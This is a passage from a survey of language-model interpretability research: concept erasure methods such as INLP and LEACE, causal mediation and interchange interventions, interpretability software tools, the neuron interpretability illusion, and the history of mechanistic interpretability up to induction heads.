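INLP raised the correlation between GloVe's word similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489, which had seemed a useful side effect. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got almost the same improvement, to 0.478, with one mean projection followed by 34 random ones. Most of INLP's later rounds were therefore acting like the removal of random directions, which happened to help on this test.

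In mean projection, a few extreme vectors can pull an average away from the rest of the group. The method also leaves non-linear information in the vectors, and a classifier with a hidden layer still recovered gender from them with 81.6% accuracy.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed why averages are the right target by proving that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex measure of error, if and only if every class has the same average vector. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. With a linear classifier and a convex error, replacing each vector with its class average never raises the expected error. If all the averages are equal, the classifier then gets the same input for every class, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

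Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", is the one that changes the vectors least:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors. $W$ rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part correlated with the labels, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from $x$ removes the property.

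The next table shows the results of applying both methods to the four words from the INLP example. The averages are (0, 2) for the singular nouns and (2, 4) for the plural ones, so mean projection removes the direction (2, 2).

| Word | Original vector | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| dogs | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| cat | (0, 4) | (−2, 2) | (1, 5) |
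| cats | (2, 6) | (−2, 2) | (1, 5) |

Unlike INLP, both LEACE and mean projection make singular and plural identical in one step and keep cats distinct from dogs. LEACE moves the vectors by an average squared distance of 2, while mean projection moves them by 12, or by 4 if one centres the data first.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the layer experiment with visible words and 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 directions and still didn't remove the tags completely, while LEACE removed 17. With LEACE, word prediction dropped most at layer 11, where Elazar and colleagues had found the largest drop with INLP. With INLP, Belrose and colleagues found it at layer 6, so two INLP experiments on the same model gave different results for where BERT uses part of speech.

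Because LEACE does so little damage, researchers can apply it to every layer of a model in turn. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, removing part of speech this way raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method, SAL, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting each token from its frequency alone (2.90). These results indicate that LLaMA uses part of speech, but the estimate of how much depends on the erasure method.

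*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) still uses LEACE as its main eraser for a whole dataset, but points out that a linear score can rank one group above the other more often than chance even when the groups have equal averages. A property erased from a whole dataset may also remain detectable within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues had noted, for example, that gender could be undetectable across all professions but still detectable among nurses.

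### The reproduction of amnesic probing

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the original experiment with all three methods on the three properties for which data were available. Fokkens and Sommerauer had also worked on mean projection. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in percent, which was 94.1 before any removal.

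| Property | INLP: random / targeted | Mean projection: random / targeted | LEACE: random / targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| dependency label | 4.7 / 8.7 | 94.0 / 79.5 | 93.7 / 86.8 |
| part of speech, 45 tags | 4.9 / 14.6 | 93.9 / 65.4 | 94.0 / 71.0 |
| part of speech, 12 tags | 90.2 / 73.0 | 94.1 / 86.9 | 94.0 / 90.2 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases. By the original paper's standard, those two results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. The original paper's most striking result, for fine-grained part of speech, did not reproduce. INLP had to remove 765 directions this time, compared with 585 originally, and removing that many random directions leaves almost nothing of the representation. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to random factors in INLP's training.

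The better methods, mean projection and LEACE, removed only 45 directions for the fine-grained tags, and accuracy fell to 65.4% and 71.0%, respectively. Removing 45 random directions made almost no difference. Restoring the labels raised accuracy to 96.8% with either method. BERT's last layer still seems to contain part-of-speech information that the output stage uses, but removing it lowers accuracy by roughly 25 points rather than 80.

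The random control is easier to pass with so few directions. On average, 45 random directions out of 768 contain only about 6% of a vector's squared length, so removing them would rarely do much harm. A stricter control would remove 45 directions that matter for something else. The results come from a single run, although the researchers report similar numbers from other runs.

### Correlated properties

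A more careful erasure method doesn't solve every problem. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on a correlated property even when the property it is trained to detect would be enough for perfect accuracy.

Their example is a classifier that predicts people's profession without using gender. In this version with invented numbers, the first number in each vector represents gender (positive for men) and the second represents profession (positive for surgeons).

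| Person | Vector | After one round of INLP for gender |
|---|---|---|
| man, surgeon | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| man, surgeon | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| man, nurse | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| woman, nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| woman, nurse | (−3, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| woman, surgeon | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The first number alone separates men from women, with the closest people at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The two closest people also differ in profession, so tilting the classifier to $w = (1, 1)$ increases this distance to about 1.4. A classifier trained to maximize this distance therefore uses profession as well as gender. When INLP removes this direction, the second number, which the profession classifier uses, becomes negative for two of the men and positive for two of the women, whatever their jobs. The profession classifier had ignored gender but now depends on it, and its accuracy falls. Someone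 who looked only at the drop in accuracy would conclude that the classifier had used gender before the removal.

Kumar and colleagues observed such drops in practice. They trained classifiers on examples with only one value of a property, so that the classifiers couldn't learn to use it, and then applied INLP. One classifier predicted whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of negation words such as *never*. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP, INLP reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

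They called amnesic probing flawed for this reason, but they considered only the drop in performance, not the method's two controls. The control that removes random directions would probably miss the problem, since random directions rarely coincide with the useful ones. The control that gives back the gender labels is more likely to detect it, because those labels wouldn't restore the lost information about profession.

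Mean projection does better in this example. It removes the direction (7, 1), which is almost purely gender, and all six people keep the right profession. Stronger correlations would tilt this direction too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a newer method, SPLINCE, that tries to avoid the damage by preserving the correlation between the vectors and the main task's labels. For language, the difficulty is partly one of definition, because part of speech is correlated with word order, word frequency and meaning, and it is unclear what removing it alone would mean.

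### Swapping instead of removing

A cleaned vector may be unlike anything the network normally produces. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by running the network on two inputs and copying an internal value from one run into the other.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) borrowed the framework for such tests from causal statistics. A medical treatment can affect a patient's health directly or through a mediator, such as blood pressure. In the paper's study of gender bias, the treatment is a change to the text, the outcome is the model's prediction, and the mediators are neurons or attention heads.

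Suppose a model continues *the nurse said that* with *she* more often than *he*, and we want to know how much of this preference goes through one attention head. Let $y$ be the probability of *he* divided by the probability of *she*. We change *nurse* to *man*, either for the whole network or only for that head. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Input text | Head's output comes from | *he* | *she* | $y$ |
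|---|---|---|---|---|
| the nurse said that | the nurse said that | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| the man said that | the man said that | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| the nurse said that | the man said that | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| the man said that | the nurse said that | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |

Each effect is the relative change in $y$ from the first row. The total effect is $6/0.25 - 1 = 23$. The indirect effect, which goes through the head, is $1/0.25 - 1 = 3$, and the direct effect, which bypasses it, is $5/0.25 - 1 = 19$. The indirect and direct effects don't have to add up to the total, because the head can interact with the rest of the network. In this example, the head alone is enough to make *he* as likely as *she*, but most of the effect bypasses it.

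Unlike amnesic probing, this method requires no probe and no labels inside the network. It locates the parts that carry an effect but doesn't reveal what they compute. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger and colleagues (2020) used swaps to test a hypothesis about what such parts compute. They studied a BERT model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. A simple algorithm for this first determines how the two words are related, then reverses the relation if the sentences contain a negation.

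If BERT works this way, some vector inside it should store the relation between the words. Consider two examples:

- *She owns a poodle*, so *she owns a dog*. The second word is broader, and the sentence follows.
- *She doesn't own a dog*, so *she doesn't own a poodle*. The second word is narrower, and because of the negation the sentence follows here too.

We now take the vector that supposedly stores the relation in the first example and copy it into the second. The algorithm would then have a broader word and a negation, so its answer would change to "doesn't follow". If BERT's answer changes in the same way, the vector behaves like the algorithm's stored relation. The vector can't simply contain the final answer, because that was the same in both examples. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention.

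They tried 36 locations, three tokens at each of 12 layers, and chose the most promising, the vector for the second sentence's changed word at layer 3. There they found four sets of examples, containing 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples respectively, in which BERT's answers changed as the algorithm predicts. A search procedure picked these sets because they matched the algorithm, so the result supports the title's modest claim that BERT partially implements it.

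*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) developed the idea into a general method. A researcher writes down an algorithm, pairs each of its variables with a location in the network, and checks whether the same swap has the same result in both. The study concentrated on pairs of examples where the swap changes the network's output, since a location that doesn't affect the output could otherwise pass many of the tests. Its successor, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looked for variables spread across a representation. In *CausalGym*, Arora and colleagues later compared this kind of search with probes.

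Causal mediation has since become a common framework for the field. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use it to classify interpretability research by the kind of component each study intervenes on. They complain that most studies still use ad-hoc evaluations, which makes methods hard to compare. The tests also support different conclusions:

| Test | What a positive result can establish | What it leaves open |
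|---|---|---|
| Probe | The representation encodes the property in a form the probe can extract | Whether the network uses it |
| Removal, with controls | The output depends on something in the removed directions | Whether that is the property or something correlated with it |
| Swap of one component | The component carries part of an input's effect on the output | What information the component holds |
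| Interchange intervention | On the tested examples, a location behaves like a variable in a given algorithm | Whether another algorithm would fit as well, and what happens on other examples |

In every row of the table, a negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. The property may be present in a form that the probe or eraser misses, a later layer may recover it, or another component may perform the same function, since many of BERT's attention heads seem to duplicate one another.

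## Software for looking inside language models, 2016 to 2026

Probing a network or swapping its internal vectors takes a lot of programming, much of it specific to one model. From 2016, researchers packaged the common steps into free software. The older tools mostly display a network's internal values or score its input words, while the newer ones let researchers change the internal values as the network runs.

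### Viewers for hidden states and attention

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presented a viewer built at Harvard for LSTMs and other recurrent networks. The viewer draws the value of each hidden-state unit as a line along the text. The user selects a phrase, such as *a little prince*, and a threshold. LSTMVis finds the units that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase, then lists the 50 passages in the corpus that best match this set of active units.

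In an LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, selecting the phrase *a very marked improvement* returned only other noun phrases, even though they began with different words. Strobelt and colleagues wrote that the tool could not confirm the pattern this suggested, so they ran a separate analysis of all annotated multi-word phrases. The activity patterns of noun phrases and verb phrases formed separate groups. Single units were rarely interpretable in text, apart from a few that responded to quotes, brackets and commas. Only about 10% of the website's visitors tried the online demo, and most of those stayed with the examples from the introductory video.

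For translation systems with attention, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Seq-Vis*, built a debugging tool at IBM, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon. In their main example, a system should have translated a German sentence as *The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets*. It wrote *when it gets to the streets* and lost the word *dunkel* ("dark"). The user looks for the fault one stage at a time:

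1. The tool lists the 20 vectors from the training data that are closest to the encoder's vector for *dunkel*. Most belong to similar uses of the word, so the encoder seems to have worked.
2. The decoder's states around the error resemble training examples that continue with *dark*, *darker* or *darkness*, so the decoder seems fine too.
3. The attention weight on *dunkel* is high at the right moment.
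4. The system gives *to* a slightly higher probability than *dark* as the next word.
5. The system keeps only a few of the likeliest partial translations at each step, and none of them contains *dark*.

The user then clicks on *dark* to force the system to use it, and the rest of the translation comes out right. Strobelt and colleagues blamed the narrow search for the error, but the prediction stage had also ranked the wrong word first, so the diagnosis is partly a matter of judgement. Clicking on the word gives better evidence than the displays because it shows what happens when one choice changes.

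*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, a viewer for BERT and GPT-2 made at the Palo Alto Research Center. It draws attention as lines between words, displays all the heads as thumbnails, and can show the query and key vectors that produce a single weight. Vig found a GPT-2 head in which *She* attends strongly to *nurse* and *He* attends more to *doctor*. This suggested where a gender bias might come from, but two example sentences can't establish that the head causes it. A year later, Vig and others tested such heads by intervening on them in a causal mediation study.

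BertViz's most detailed view revealed a GPT-2 head that gives less attention to words the further back they are. The head's query vectors were nearly the same for every word except the first, so its attention apparently depends little on what the words are. Vig and Belinkov's *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) also used BertViz on GPT-2 and includes an example of a head that attends mainly to the previous token.

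Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) cited the dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions as a reason not to display attention alone in *exBERT*. The tool, from IBM and Harvard, works with transformers generally and also searches an annotated text for the tokens whose vectors are most similar to a chosen token's. The researchers masked *escape* in *The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city* and searched *The Wizard of Oz*. In an early layer, the blank's nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and determiners. Some verbs appeared at layer 5, and from layer 6 BERT seemed to clearly identify the missing word as a verb.

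Hoover and colleagues also looked for heads that link the hidden verb to its object, *din*. No single head in the layer did this, but a pair did, with some errors. They found the pair by trying combinations on one sentence, so its role is a hypothesis to test on other sentences.

### Saliency and edited inputs

Other tools help users find out which words mattered to a prediction. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) added saliency maps to AllenNLP, the Allen Institute's NLP library. The maps worked for any model in the library, including BERT. The toolkit could also edit the input in two ways, one of which was to swap words until the prediction changed. In a positive review that ended *I would recommend it to anyone!*, replacing *anyone* with *inadequate* made a classifier label the review negative.

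The other method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word with the smallest gradient as long as the prediction stays the same. For a model that labels names, the words *in downtown* were enough to produce the label "location". The shortened inputs are usually nonsense, unlike anything in the training data. They show which words are sufficient for a prediction, but the model may have relied on different words in the full sentence.

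Google's Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) put saliency maps, attention, accuracy scores and an input editor on one screen. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, designed it for any model that can run from Python, including classifiers and text generators. In one of their sessions, the user wants to know how well a BERT classifier of film reviews handles negation:

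1. The user searches the test sentences for *not* and finds 56. The score table updates to this selection, and BERT has classified all 56 correctly.
2. The user opens one of them, the negative *It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie*. The saliency maps highlight *not* and *ultimate*.
3. The user deletes *not*, and the prediction becomes strongly positive.
4. The user restores *not* and replaces *ultimate* with *worst*. The prediction is now mildly positive, as it should be.

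The two edits support the saliency map, though only for this sentence. LIT can also compare groups of examples. In sentences about occupations where fewer than 25% of workers are women, a coreference model correctly linked male pronouns to the worker 83% of the time and female pronouns only 37.5% of the time. The interface could handle about 10,000 examples at once.

Explaining generated text is harder than explaining a classification, because every new word needs its own set of scores and the words already generated count as input. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) built *Inseq*, a library for this task, at Groningen, Amsterdam and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. It works with the common text-generating transformers available from Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models.

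Sarti and colleagues tested a Turkish-to-English translation system on 49 occupations. Turkish has one pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it". The system showed a clear bias, choosing "she" for only 5 of the occupations. They then measured how much the occupation word mattered to the choice of pronoun and compared this with how far the occupation's workforce is from an even gender split. Kendall's τ was 0.25 with gradients and 0.22 with gradients multiplied by inputs. With integrated gradients it was only 0.09, which was not statistically significant, so the explanation for the bias depends on the saliency method.

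Inseq's other example concerns where GPT-2 stores facts. The researchers used gradients to compute how much each layer's activations favoured *Paris* over *Rome* after the prompt *The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of*. The results, averaged over 1,000 statements, closely matched those of an earlier intervention study by Meng and colleagues. The method needed only one forward and one backward pass, but it estimates effects that an intervention measures directly. Sarti and colleagues advised against using Inseq's explanations in high-risk settings.

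### Libraries for neurons and probes

In this literature, a neuron often means a single number in a network's vectors. *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018) presents a toolkit from the Qatar Computing Research Institute and MIT that ranks neurons by their importance to the network or to an external task. Users can see where in a text a neuron is active, switch it off to measure the loss of accuracy, or change its value to control the network's behaviour. Members of the same team reported in 2020 that individual neurons or small groups account for particular linguistic properties.

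*diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020) combined several analysis techniques with a module that extracts a network's activations for a whole corpus, the first step in any probing experiment. *Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) offered a similar range of functions for Hugging Face transformers. It collects saliency scores and neuron activations while a model generates text, and it can group neurons that are active on the same words. In BERT, one such group tends to respond to punctuation and others to pronouns. Alammar also found that a model's hidden states gain syntactic information even when its intermediate feed-forward networks seem to contain less of it.

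### The interpretability illusion

Researchers often label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that this can produce a convincing label that is wrong. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT-base and kept the start marker's vector from the last layer. Then they listed the sentences with the highest values for single neurons. For neuron 221, the results depended on the collection:

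- In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears.
- In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940.
- In novels, they described characters taking something out, such as a walkie-talkie from a coat.

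To find out how common this was, two people looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. They did not know whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Some sets came from a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
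| highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions were as easy to label as neurons, so being easy to label is not evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

An invented example with vectors of two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose Quora questions about songs have vectors near (5, 8), and other Quora questions have vectors near (1, 8). Wikipedia sentences that open with a date have vectors near (5, −8), and other Wikipedia sentences have vectors near (1, −8). If the neuron's activation is the first number, the neuron will look like a song detector on Quora and a date detector on Wikipedia.

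BERT's vectors have both properties this requires. A linear classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy, so they occupy different regions. Similar sentences are also close together, so the top sentences for almost any direction tend to share a topic. The annotators' imagination also contributed, since the most generous annotator found almost three times as many patterns per direction as the strictest.

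Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. In a single collection, 23 to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed it in all four collections, but that is still far more than would do so by chance.

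They recommended testing any interpretation on several datasets. Their evidence comes mainly from whole-sentence vectors in the last layer, and they looked only informally at layers 2 and 7, so the illusion may be weaker or stronger for individual words. The organizers of BlackboxNLP (2026) cited the paper when they invited researchers to check whether published interpretability results hold on other datasets and models.

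Neuron browsing has since moved towards sparse autoencoders, models trained without labels to express a network's vectors as combinations of a few features from a large set. *ConceptTracer* (2026) describes the website Neuronpedia as centred on these features rather than the network's own neurons. A feature labelled from its top examples in one dataset needs the same check.

### Libraries built for intervention

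Vig left manipulating the model to future work on BertViz, but it is the main function of the newer libraries. With TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda first released in 2022, a researcher can save any internal activation and add functions that edit, remove or replace activations during a run. These functions are enough for removal experiments and for swapping activations between runs on two inputs.

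pyvene, which Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues published in 2024, specializes in such swaps. It can also train the direction to be swapped, as distributed alignment search does. The third library, nnsight, comes from the team behind the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) at Northeastern University. With nnsight, the researcher writes ordinary Python code that reads or changes a value at a chosen point in the computation. The same code works on a laptop or, through NDIF's computers, on a model far too large for one.

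Earlier tools could already do much of what the newer libraries do. Ecco and diagNNose saved activations, NeuroX could switch neurons off in 2018, and Seq2Seq-Vis let users force a different word. The newer libraries let researchers change almost any internal value, so they can use one tool for many kinds of experiment. However, these libraries offer fewer visualizations, and users have to write the code.

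Researchers also disagree about when the result of an intervention is an illusion. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that swapping part of a vector can change the output as expected by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even good explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the practical examples resulted from how the swaps were trained and evaluated.

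### Maintenance in 2026

TransformerLens and nnsight are both under active development. TransformerLens (2026) released version 3.0 on 17 April, with support for 48 model architectures and 9,000 models. According to the project's migration guide, earlier versions had to fit every architecture into a single implementation, which made new architectures laborious to add. The old way of loading models still works but will be removed in the next major version, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*. nnsight's *Releases* (2026) lists two new versions in January.

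Google's PAIR group renamed LIT the Learning Interpretability Tool, and it now handles images and tables as well as text. According to PAIR's *Releases*, version 1.3 added support on Google's cloud for examining prompts to models such as Gemini and Llama. PAIR updated LIT's code in February 2026, but it updated several of its other projects the same day, so this may have been routine maintenance.

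Ecco still carries the label "alpha release" and a warning that it is not ready for production use. AllenNLP Interpret depends on AllenNLP, whose developers stopped adding features and promised to fix bugs only until 16 December 2022.

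## Safety-motivated researchers turn to language models, 2020 to 2026

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens for mechanistic interpretability research. The term comes from work on image classifiers, and most of the people who brought it to language models came from outside NLP. Many worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and hoped that understanding the models would help prevent one. NLP researchers soon complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods.

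### From image classifiers to transformers

Chris Olah coined the term at OpenAI. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and made three claims, which they called speculative. The first was that the basic units of a network are features, which are directions in a layer's vectors. The second was that weights connect the features into circuits that people can understand. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They noted that other researchers had suggested versions of the first and third claims.

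Olah and colleagues' main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves at different angles. They used the weights to work out how the network builds these curve detectors from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers. To test this explanation, they set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original. Other neurons were harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they considered such "polysemantic" neurons a major obstacle.

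Most interpretability research on images at the time used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a prediction. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) quotes two statements in which Olah explains the choice of the word "mechanistic". Many of Olah's colleagues at Google Brain distrusted saliency maps, and one had even said that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people to reconsider. The name was meant to distinguish the work from saliency maps, and was not a response to NLP research.

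Olah and several others then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described their goal as reverse engineering, like recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They hoped this would help explain current safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of more powerful models. They began with transformers that had at most two layers and no feed-forward networks, and found induction heads, which continue a sequence by looking up how it continued earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) studied induction heads in larger models.

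### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The narrow technical meaning is research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and the broad technical meaning is any research that describes a network's internals. The narrow cultural meaning is any research from the community that grew up around Olah's term. The broad cultural meaning is all interpretability research, especially on language models. The table applies these definitions to some examples.

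| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP's sentence pairs | no | no | no | yes |
| Hewitt and Manning's structural probe | no | yes | no | yes |
| Vig and colleagues' causal mediation study | yes | yes | no | yes |
| a sparse autoencoder from Anthropic, without interventions | no | yes | yes | yes |
| induction heads | yes | yes | yes | yes |

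Vig and colleagues' study is more mechanistic, by the narrow technical definition, than a sparse autoencoder that nobody has tested with interventions, but people have been more likely to call the autoencoder mechanistic.

Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires an explanation to cover the whole causal path from input to output. This would exclude induction heads, because they account for only one part of the path. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) distinguishes the field both technically, by its ambition to reverse engineer networks completely, and culturally, by its strong motivation towards AI safety.

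Nanda's 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability avoided a strict definition of the field. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. The guide counted activation patching, which copies internal values between runs, as mechanistic. Its exclusion of ROME is hard to defend on technical grounds, because that 2022 study by Meng and colleagues used activation patching to find and edit facts in GPT-2.

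### Two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the NLP interpretability community. Saphra worked on *Pareto Probing* and Wiegreffe on *Attention is not not Explanation*. They discussed their paper with Olah and Nanda and thanked them for feedback, but it is still an account from the NLP side.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of the newcomers had no background in NLP, and some had none in machine learning. A training programme called MATS became a common way into the field from 2021. Until mid-2023, most of the newcomers' findings appeared on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some people concerned about AI risk opposed publishing interpretability research because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know the community existed, and the newcomers may have assumed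 that NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested.

Money also separated the groups. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that counts AI risk among its main causes, gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that this money, along with students' enthusiasm, gave NLP researchers a reason to adopt the label. Their evidence is mostly anecdotal. For example, the Cornell professor Sasha Rush asked incoming PhD students which area excited them most, and the overwhelming answer was mechanistic interpretability.

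The complaints about reinvention appeared mostly on social media, starting in 2023. Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's organizers, praised a new paper on controlling language models but wrote that it ignored about five years of research on the same topics. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

Safety-motivated researchers conceded part of this. In 2023, Nanda was rewriting a study for a peer-reviewed conference, hoping to interest academics. On a panel at BlackboxNLP that year, Nanda accepted that such efforts had not extended to specialized NLP venues. One deterrent was ACL's restrictive preprint policy, which it had dropped by 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes Olah as a pioneer of systematic research on what happens inside neural networks, but admits that his account of this history is influenced by his personal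 experience at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Which methods were reinvented?

The charge is strongest for linear probes. NLP researchers were training them by 2015, and Hewitt and Liang published their control tasks in 2019. Later researchers who trained a probe on a language model were using an old method with known weaknesses.

The charge is weaker for sparse autoencoders. NLP researchers had been interested in sparse representations since at least 2018, but mostly for word vectors. Shauli Ravfogel, who had developed INLP, complained that one post repeated many published claims without acknowledging them. He exempted the autoencoder from this complaint, but added that many of the findings probably didn't need it.

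Nanda's guide credited activation patching to the ROME paper of 2022, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both used it on neural networks in 2020. Geiger and colleagues published their study at BlackboxNLP. Belinkov co-wrote both Vig's paper and the ROME paper, so the work Nanda credited also came partly from the older NLP community.

In 2023, Nanda introduced attribution patching, which made patching practical on a larger scale by using gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once. It also brought gradient-based attribution back into mechanistic interpretability, a field whose name was meant to set it apart from work on saliency maps.

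The logit lens came from the newcomers' side. A LessWrong user called nostalgebraist published it in 2020. A transformer normally turns its final vector into predictions by multiplying it by an output matrix $W_U$. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector $x_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U\, x_\ell)$$

The result can be read as the model's provisional prediction at that layer. For example, when a 12-layer model completes *the capital of France is*, the lens might show *the* as the most likely next word at layer 4 and *Paris* at layer 9.

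In a near precedent from NLP, Liu and colleagues had trained a new output stage on each layer of ELMo in 2019 to see how well that layer predicted words. The logit lens uses the model's own output matrix, so it has no probe that could learn the task by itself. Geva and colleagues, among others, later took up the idea. Saphra and Wiegreffe still class the logit lens with the probing methods and cite critics who find its causal explanations incomplete. In the example, *Paris* may be readable at layer 9 even if the later layers don't rely on it.

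Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis of attention patterns built on earlier work. They cited studies that matched attention heads to grammar, as well as the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They scaled attention weights by the length of the value vectors, a method they credited to Kobayashi and colleagues, and wrote that many of their conceptual points might not be new. They saw their goal as the main difference, because they wanted to explain the computation from start to finish, while earlier researchers had described what heads attend to.

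That goal had a precedent in NLP too. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues had effectively described a circuit when they found the LSTM units that store a subject's number and traced the connections that control when those units keep it. But LSTMs have no attention heads, and nobody had yet explained how one attention head in a language model uses another's output.

### How induction heads work

Suppose a text reads *Lake Tilsa froze. Lake*, and the model has never encountered the invented name *Tilsa*. A person would guess that *Tilsa* comes next. A transformer can do this with two attention heads in successive layers:

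1. In layer 1, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The vector for *Tilsa* now also records that the token before it was *Lake*.
2. In layer 2, an induction head looks from the second *Lake* for a position whose previous token was *Lake*. It finds *Tilsa*.
3. The induction head copies *Tilsa* into the prediction, which makes *Tilsa* more likely as the next token.

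The table shows the induction head's attention from the second *Lake*. In this invented example, a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0.

| Token | Previous token, copied by layer 1 | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| Tilsa | Lake | 4 | 0.932 |
| froze | Tilsa | 0 | 0.017 |
| . | froze | 0 | 0.017 |
| Lake | . | 0 | 0.017 |

Without the previous-token head, all five scores would be 0 and each token would get a weight of 0.2. The induction head's attention pattern shows that it attends to *Tilsa*, but not that this depends on the previous-token head.

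The weights show the dependence. Let $e_j$ be the starting vector of the token at position $j$, and let the matrix $P$ stand for what the previous-token head copies. If we ignore the other heads, the vector after layer 1 is $x_j = e_j + P e_{j-1}$. The induction head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is then

$$x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j = x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, e_j + x_i^{T} W_{QK} P\, e_{j-1}$$

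where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The first term depends on the token at position $j$ and the second on the token before it. In an induction head, the second term is large when the token before position $j$ is the same as the token at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head changes the later head's keys.

Previous-token heads were already known. Vig and Belinkov had shown one in GPT-2 in 2019, and BERT has many heads that attend to neighbouring tokens. The advance was to explain how such a head makes another head's behaviour possible. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that this went beyond earlier work on individual heads.

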